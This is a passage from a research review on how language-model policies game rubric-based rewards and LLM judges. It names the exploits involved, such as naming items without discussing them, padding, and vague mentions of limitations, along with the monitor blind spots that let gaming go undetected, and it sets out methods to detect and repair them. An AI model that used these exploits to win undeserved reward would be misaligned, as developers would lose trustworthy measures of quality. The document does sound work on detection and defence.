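The training judge's scores barely distinguish the three runs, but the independent judge rates both dropout runs higher. With half the criteria hidden, the share of criteria given undeserved credit fell from 40.4 to 37.2 percent in medicine and from 37.3 to 29.5 percent in science. With 60 percent hidden, the medical score fell below the score without dropout.

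Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Without dropout, the science score peaked at 67.5, so stopping that run at its peak would have given a much better model than training to the end with dropout. A developer needs an independent judge to find the peak, but only for occasional tests.

Some of the smaller gains may also be due to chance. For the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, hiding half the criteria raised the score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings reached only 23.1. Most of the other comparisons are based on one run each.

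Dropout works less well when some criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same recommendation, hiding each criterion independently half the time hides all three only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group together, so all three are hidden half the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain is again from the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, where ordinary dropout did better by 1.1 points in an earlier pair of runs.

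They also tested the opposite approach with POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. Its late score in medicine was 27.0, below the 28.2 without intervention, and it had more undeserved credit than any other medical run. They suggest that the criteria on which answers differ are often those the policy is learning to game. The difference is small, and they used a modified version of POW3R, but any rule that moves weight towards whatever is changing risks favouring the criteria being gamed. Dropout avoids this by treating all criteria alike, and it leaves the trade-off between criteria to whoever set the original weights.

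### Reweighting and rewriting together

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, change both the weights and the wording of the criteria between stages of training to address a severe form of undeserved credit, in which the judge passes a criterion although the required content is entirely missing. When they deleted the required content from 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent.

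MetaRubric therefore has the judge give each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. It then uses only the lowest of the three.

To adjust the weights, Fan and Yoon group criteria by importance, from nice-to-have to contraindication, and by whether the requirement changes when one fact in the question changes. After each stage, a separate grading pass measures how often the policy fails each group. Every group has an adjustment τ, which starts at zero:

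new τ = τ + η·(group's failure rate − average failure rate)

weight = base weight · exp(τ)

If η is 0.5 and a group fails 60 percent of the time against an average of 40 percent, τ rises by 0.1 and the weights in that group rise by about 10 percent. Limits on τ preserve the order of importance set in the rubric, so an optional criterion that the policy often misses cannot outweigh an essential one. Within those limits, the policy's errors determine the exact weights.

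Reweighting alone could make gaming worse. If a criterion is worded only as "considers the patient's location", a remark that guidelines vary by region may earn credit at any weight, and a higher weight increases that credit. MetaRubric can rewrite the criterion to require that the answer include a question about the location. It accepts a revision only if the new wording makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

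With Qwen3-4B, the score on HealthBench-Hard's accuracy criteria was 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with MetaRubric. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that used neither rubric revision nor changing weights, scored 13.3. MetaRubric did better on most of the other tests, including PubMedQA, where answers can be checked against a reference. It scored 78.4 percent on PubMedQA, compared with 72.4 for GRPO and 76.6 for Dr. GRPO.

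Fan and Yoon then trained a new model on MetaRubric's final rubric, keeping the rubric fixed. The model scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, less than ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. They suggest that updating the rubric helps because the updates follow the policy's errors, so criteria that suit a late stage of training may be wrong for an early one. This result fits the idea that the best weights depend on what the policy can already do, though each result comes from a single run.

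### Adding criteria when new faults appear

Rewording criteria can't help when none of them covers a fault. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria at every training step. For each question, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. The language model o3-mini lists differences that the rubric misses, turns them into new criteria with weights, and removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria per question.

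The mathematical argument for the method is that the error in the training signal has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding genuine criteria lowers that limit, but the argument doesn't cover adding mistaken ones.

An example from Rezaei and colleagues shows how a mistaken criterion could arise. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. The researchers regard the added remark that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a good feature that the rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on the remark would reward an error.

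Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8 percent over training on the original rubrics alone. Their tests included fixed rubrics without the new criteria, so the improvement wasn't limited to those criteria. Still, the method leaves much of the trade-off between criteria to o3-mini. The general questions started with an average of 10.4 human-written criteria. With equal weights, adding eight more would reduce the human-written criteria's share of the points to about 57 percent.

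### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can also stop being useful because the policy has become too good for it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors in ranking the best answers cause most of the harm to the policy, because training makes high-scoring answers exponentially more likely.

Suppose the true quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1. By their formula, with a drift penalty of β = 0.1, training on a perfect score produces answers that beat the original model's 90 percent of the time. If the score reverses the order within the better half of answers, this win rate falls to 60 percent. Reversing the order within the worse half lowers it by only about 0.2 percentage points.

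Zhang and colleagues therefore refine each rubric before training. They score a pool of answers from strong models, give the top two to GPT-4.1, and have it add or rewrite criteria to separate them. They then score the pool again and repeat the process. The trained models, which started from Qwen3-8B-Base, gave these results on health questions:

| Rubric | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
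|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In longer runs, the win rate began to collapse after about 60 steps with the initial rubrics and after about 160 with the most refined ones. Refining the rubrics therefore delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. On pairs of strong answers, scores from even the most refined rubrics matched the judge's preference only 47.9 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent for the initial rubrics, with ties counted as wrong.

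What counts as excellent depends on GPT-4.1, which wrote the refinements, and on the models that supplied the answers. GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates, so some of the gain in win rate may reflect its own preferences. The HealthBench gains are better evidence because physicians wrote those criteria.

### Weights for each question

Different questions may call for different trade-offs even if the policy never changes. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict the weights for a new question from the question alone. To get training targets, they use several reward models to score answers that people preferred, then convert the scores into weights that add up to 1.

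On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat questions, a model trained with the predicted weights won 63.5 percent of comparisons, while one trained with equal weights won 44.2 percent. The equal-weight model was a poor baseline, since a model trained in the ordinary way on one reward won 55.3 percent.

The method's way of deriving weights is questionable. If a preferred answer scores 2 for honesty and 1 for helpfulness, the conversion gives honesty a weight of 0.73 (at a temperature of 1). But the rejected answer may also have scored 2 for honesty, in which case honesty had nothing to do with the choice. A reward model that tends to produce high scores also gets more weight, regardless of what people care about. The method could therefore favour criteria that are easy to satisfy, which are often the easiest to game.

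Liu, Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that adaptive weights do better than fixed ones. But the published theorem only sets a lower limit on the adaptive method's distance from the ideal, and a lower limit near zero doesn't show that the distance is small.

### Separate policies for separate rewards

All these methods combine the scores before updating the policy. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, instead train one policy for each reward and combine the policies when generating text. They also train a policy to produce answers that fail on any of the rewards, so that the combination can steer away from such answers. All the policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix.

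To choose each word, the system adds up the policies' scores for every candidate, using adjustable weights, and subtracts a share of the failure policy's score. Suppose a helpfulness policy scores two candidate words 2 and 1, a safety policy scores them 0 and 2, and we ignore the failure policy. With a weight of 0.5 on each policy, the totals are 1 and 1.5, so the second word scores higher. Changing the weights to 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on safety makes the totals 1.5 and 1.25, which puts the first word ahead.

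On two science benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 62.7 overall with this method and 45.0 with GDPO, the strongest alternative. Much of the gain came from following the required format more often. On the harder benchmark, correct formatting rose from 26.3 to 81.3 percent, and accuracy rose from 28.4 to 33.0 percent. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 0.6 points higher overall than with the best alternative.

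Liang and colleagues also tested three sets of weights on a tool-use benchmark without retraining. The measure for each reward was highest when the policy for that reward had the largest weight. Whoever runs the model can therefore set the trade-off when the model is used, or let users set it. Each added reward requires extra memory and computation.

Separating the rewards doesn't make any of them harder to game. A policy trained only to please users has no helpfulness reward to restrain it, so it depends on the other policies for balance. If the operator discovered after release that this policy was gaming its reward, they could lower its weight immediately. This might not remove the behaviour completely, because training on each reward also changes the parameters that all the policies share.

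## Testing whether a criterion is being gamed

An operator has to detect gaming before responding to it, and can't detect it from the optimised score alone, because that score rises whether the text is improving or the criterion is being gamed. The tests that need the fewest resources use existing answers and require no training, and developers can still fix the faults these tests uncover.

### Editing answers before training

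One such test changes an answer in a known way and scores it again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the results for the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale of 100, under three of the rewards compared earlier:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
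| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase is a control. It keeps the meaning, so an ideal score wouldn't change, but rewording alone raises the score by about one point. Under the weighted sum, naming an item adds 7.3 points, far more than the paraphrase does. Adding a needless test or dropping the key advice changes the score no more than the paraphrase does, although a doctor would regard both as serious faults. If the effects add up, an answer that drops the key advice and names one more item gains 6.4 points. ProRubric penalises the needless test clearly but the missing advice only slightly.

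The researchers made similar edits in three other subjects. The last column shows how training on the weighted sum later changed the scores on their four general criteria:

| Subject | Name an item | Add detail nobody asked for | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

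The warning from the edits was correct for medicine. But extra detail raised scores more in writing than in science, and training improved the writing. An edit test can therefore find an incentive without showing whether a policy will follow it or how much harm that would do. It also covers only the edits that somebody thought of.

The same method can test a single criterion, such as the one the researchers added for directness, scope and fit to the user. The training judge failed 54.0 percent of the untrained model's answers on it. Adding terms from the rubric raised the failure rate to 81.7 percent, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1 percent, about the same as paraphrasing did (56.3 percent). The criterion therefore penalises padding but barely penalises the loss of the main point. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures among the unedited answers, it found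 52 percent of them unwarranted.

### Agreeing with people is not enough

Developers usually choose a scoring method because its scores agree with people's. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that a score that will be optimised needs both statistical and strategic alignment. They study metrics that compare a text with a reference text written for the same task. A metric has statistical alignment if its scores correlate with human ratings, and strategic alignment if its scores fall when an edit removes relevant information and don't rise when an edit adds none.

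To test strategic alignment, they apply an edit to n texts and calculate the average change:

Δ = (1/n) · sum of (score after the edit − score before it)

Degradation tests make a text worse, for example by deleting every other sentence or reversing a review's verdict, and a metric passes if Δ is significantly below zero. Manipulation tests make changes such as adding empty filler, hedging every claim or exaggerating every claim, and a metric passes if Δ is not significantly above zero.

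Xu and colleagues ran these tests on seven data sets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Four of the sets had the ratings needed to calculate correlations:

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Degradation tests failed, of 37 | Manipulation tests failed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
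| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| TVD-MI (compares whole texts) | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| New metric (compares statements) | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The judges agreed best with people but failed most of the manipulation tests. TVD-MI, an earlier metric, passed every manipulation test, but so would a metric that gave every text the same score. It is therefore necessary to test both agreement with people and resistance to manipulation.

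The new metric splits the reference into single statements, and a language model checks whether the candidate text supports each one. The score is the candidate's support for these statements minus its support for statements taken from an unrelated reference. A vague sentence that would fit any text gains nothing, because it supports both references about equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as a judge but not as the checker in this metric, so the protection comes from the metric's design and not from a better model.

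The theory behind the design uses mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. Editing an answer without learning more about the task cannot raise its mutual information with an independent reference. But a metric can only estimate mutual information. If the average estimate is never wrong by more than ε for the original or edited answers, such an edit can raise the average score by at most 2ε, with one ε from overestimating the edited answers and the other from underestimating the originals. The guarantee is weak when ε is large, as it may be for strange texts that the checking model handles badly.

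Some of the judges' apparent failures may be correct judgements. The rephrasing instructions allowed a model to reorganise a review, and a better-organised review may deserve a higher score. In the hardest degradation test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote new texts from limited information, such as the question alone. On one medical data set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored these answers 1.18 standard deviations above the originals, and some of them may have been better.

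The new metric also needs a reference text, and its scores agree with people's less closely than the judges' scores do. Xu and colleagues used a fixed list of edits, but a policy in training can find others.

### Attacking the rubric

A language model can search for such weaknesses before training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use one to attack a rubric and another to repair it:

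1. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to satisfy the whole rubric but still be bad.
2. The attack succeeds if the usual judge gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that it has a serious defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

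The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric checks the location too. A general criterion against false statements would cover more, because an answer could include any number of others.

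On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written directly from the question and 74.0 percent for the refinement method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer.

The gains in training were smaller. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 24.3 percent for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 22.8 percent for the best alternative, and 42.4 percent for Qwen3-4B, compared with 42.2 percent. These benchmarks measure general quality, so they give only indirect evidence that the repairs reduced gaming.

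Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. The requirement for full marks also means that the attacks, like the "hackable" label used by Qi and colleagues, miss a policy that fails important criteria and collects points on others.

### A warning sign from the policy itself

During training, the exploitation rate shows which criteria earn undeserved credit, but calculating it requires three strong models to mark every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalisation gap, which needs no judge and compares how the policy writes with and without seeing the rubric.

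At each checkpoint, they show the policy the rubric along with each of 300 questions and have it write ten answers per question. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer in two situations, when it sees both the question and the rubric and when it sees only the question:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it. The gap is −0.4, so hiding the rubric makes a typical token about 67 percent as likely. If the average without the rubric later rises to −1.1, the gap narrows to −0.2 and the ratio rises to 82 percent. The policy has become more likely to write the kind of answer it writes with the rubric even when the rubric is hidden.

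This is useful only if the answers written with the rubric in view are good, at least by the rubric's standard. The panel's scores for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the medical run with the weak judge. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, higher than the policy scored at any checkpoint without seeing it.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Both rise for most of a run, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence than the correlation. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak judge it did not show when to stop.

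The gap also worked as a stopping rule for larger policies. With 7 and 14 billion parameters, choosing by the gap gave the same checkpoint as choosing by the panel's score, and with 32 billion it gave step 325 instead of step 400. Choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, while choosing by the training judge's score lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. Stopping at the right time therefore improved these models only a little, though it would also have saved computation.

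The gap can't show which criterion a policy is gaming or whether the rubric is bad. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the last checkpoint, even though the panel rated the answers worse when it judged without the rubric.

### Measuring the detectors

Judging how well a detector works requires knowing when the gaming began. Wang and colleagues designed CHERRL, the environment with planted biases described earlier, partly to provide that starting point. They place it at the first step where the planted bonus adds enough to the average score and the feature it rewards is common enough among the highest-scoring answers. They try twelve pairs of thresholds for these conditions and use the step that comes up most often.

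For most runs, the choice of thresholds made little difference. All twelve dates for the chosen words on HealthBench fell between steps 91 and 95. For the set format on VerInstruct, the dates ranged from step 301 to step 443 because the format spread gradually.

The researchers then gave several detectors the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores from the six runs with gaming, but not the size of the bonus. Their own detector, RHDA, is an AI agent that compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it started. Another detector was Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. The fixed monitor reads three answers, with the model's reasoning, at each of sixteen evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately.

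| Detector | Runs detected | Average error, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 33 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 6 of 6 | 70 |
| Fixed monitor without scores | 3 of 6 | 72 |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 3 of 6 | 100 |

Both versions of the fixed monitor missed all three HealthBench runs. A warm closing remark looks normal in one medical answer and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer has one, so a detector needs to compare answers from different stages of training.

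The detectors worked from the logs of finished runs, so their errors measure how well they reconstruct what happened in a run, not how early they would raise an alarm. The comparison also can't measure how often a detector would give a false alarm, because every run in it contained gaming.

### Checking the trained model

Held-out criteria are the easiest check to repeat on a trained model. In further runs for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. A developer who had checked the physicians' criteria then could have stopped the run. But held-out criteria reveal only the faults that their writers anticipated, and a developer who uses them repeatedly to choose between models has begun to optimise for them.

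The judge should come from a different model family than the one used in training, because a related judge can miss much of the damage that training does. Before training, on 27.5 percent of the physicians' positive criteria, a judge related to the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. After training on the weighted sum, this rose to between 44 and 46 percent.

Judges without a rubric can notice qualities that nobody listed, but they make their own trade-offs. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the sum-trained one in 1 percent of the pairs it could decide, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 90 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised the padding when it checked for it separately. At most 1 percent of the trained answers it had preferred passed that check, compared with 35 to 42 percent of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. Apparently,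 the extra completeness outweighed the length in its judgments.

Adding model judges doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose three judges each wrongly pass 20 percent of unmet criteria. A majority vote wrongly passes about 10 percent of them if the judges' errors are independent, but 20 percent if the judges all make the same errors, however many join the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues accept that their panel may share errors with the judges it was checking.

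People are the best protection against shared errors, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree too. The physicians' agreement on HealthBench's criteria averaged 0.65, and only 0.57 for criteria about the complexity of a response. Neither of the two main studies of the medical reversal had people compare the trained and untrained models' answers.

### A protocol for one rubric

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to summarise research papers and has written this rubric:

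- states the main finding correctly (4 points)
- mentions the study's limitations (3 points)
- gives the size of the effect (2 points)
- uses no more than 150 words (1 point)

Before training, the developer makes each edit below to 200 summaries. The developer applies edits that might earn undeserved credit to summaries that fail the criterion, and edits that should lose credit to summaries that meet it. All the results in this example are invented.

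| Edit | Correct change | Change found |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the summary | 0 | +0.1 |
| Reverse the main finding | −4 | −3.6 |
| Add "The study has limitations" | 0 | +1.8 |
| Replace the effect size with a wrong number | −2 | −0.3 |

The judge catches 90 percent of the reversed findings, but it accepts the empty remark about limitations 60 percent of the time (1.8 of 3 points) and misses 85 percent of the wrong numbers. The developer rewrites the second criterion to require a specific limitation that the paper reports, and gives the judge the correct effect size for each paper.

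Next, the developer looks for bad summaries that score well without full marks. One that gets the finding wrong but meets the other three criteria scores 6, while a long one that gets only the finding right scores 4. A blank page scores 1. Setting the total to zero whenever the finding is wrong or missing fixes both problems, but it makes the judge's mistakes on that criterion more serious. The developer therefore marks 100 correct summaries by hand to check that the judge rarely fails them, and then repeats all the edits.

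During training, the developer scores summaries of 200 other papers every 50 steps. A second judge, from a different model family, marks the same summaries, and the developer records each criterion separately. The results for the limitations criterion might look like this:

| Step | Passed by training judge | Passed by second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 38% |
| 100 | 62% | 57% |
| 200 | 85% | 58% |

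Up to step 100, most of the improvement appears in both judges' scores. After that, the training judge passes another 23 percent of summaries and the second judge only another 1 percent. The developer pauses the run, reads some of the newly passed summaries, repairs the criterion or the judge, and resumes from step 100.

After training, the developer tests the old and new models on papers not used in the earlier steps. A held-out criterion checks whether each summary claims more certainty than its paper does. Two judges from different model families then compare the two models' summaries without the rubric, seeing each pair in both orders.

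Finally, people compare 100 randomly chosen pairs without knowing which model wrote which summary. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so 65 wins for the new model would be clear evidence of improvement, but 55 would not. The sample must include pairs on which the model judges agreed, because errors the judges share can appear only in those pairs. If people prefer the old summaries even though they agree that the new ones meet more of the criteria, a better judge won't help. The developer should look for a quality the rubric omits, or for points on minor criteria that outweigh a loss on an important one.
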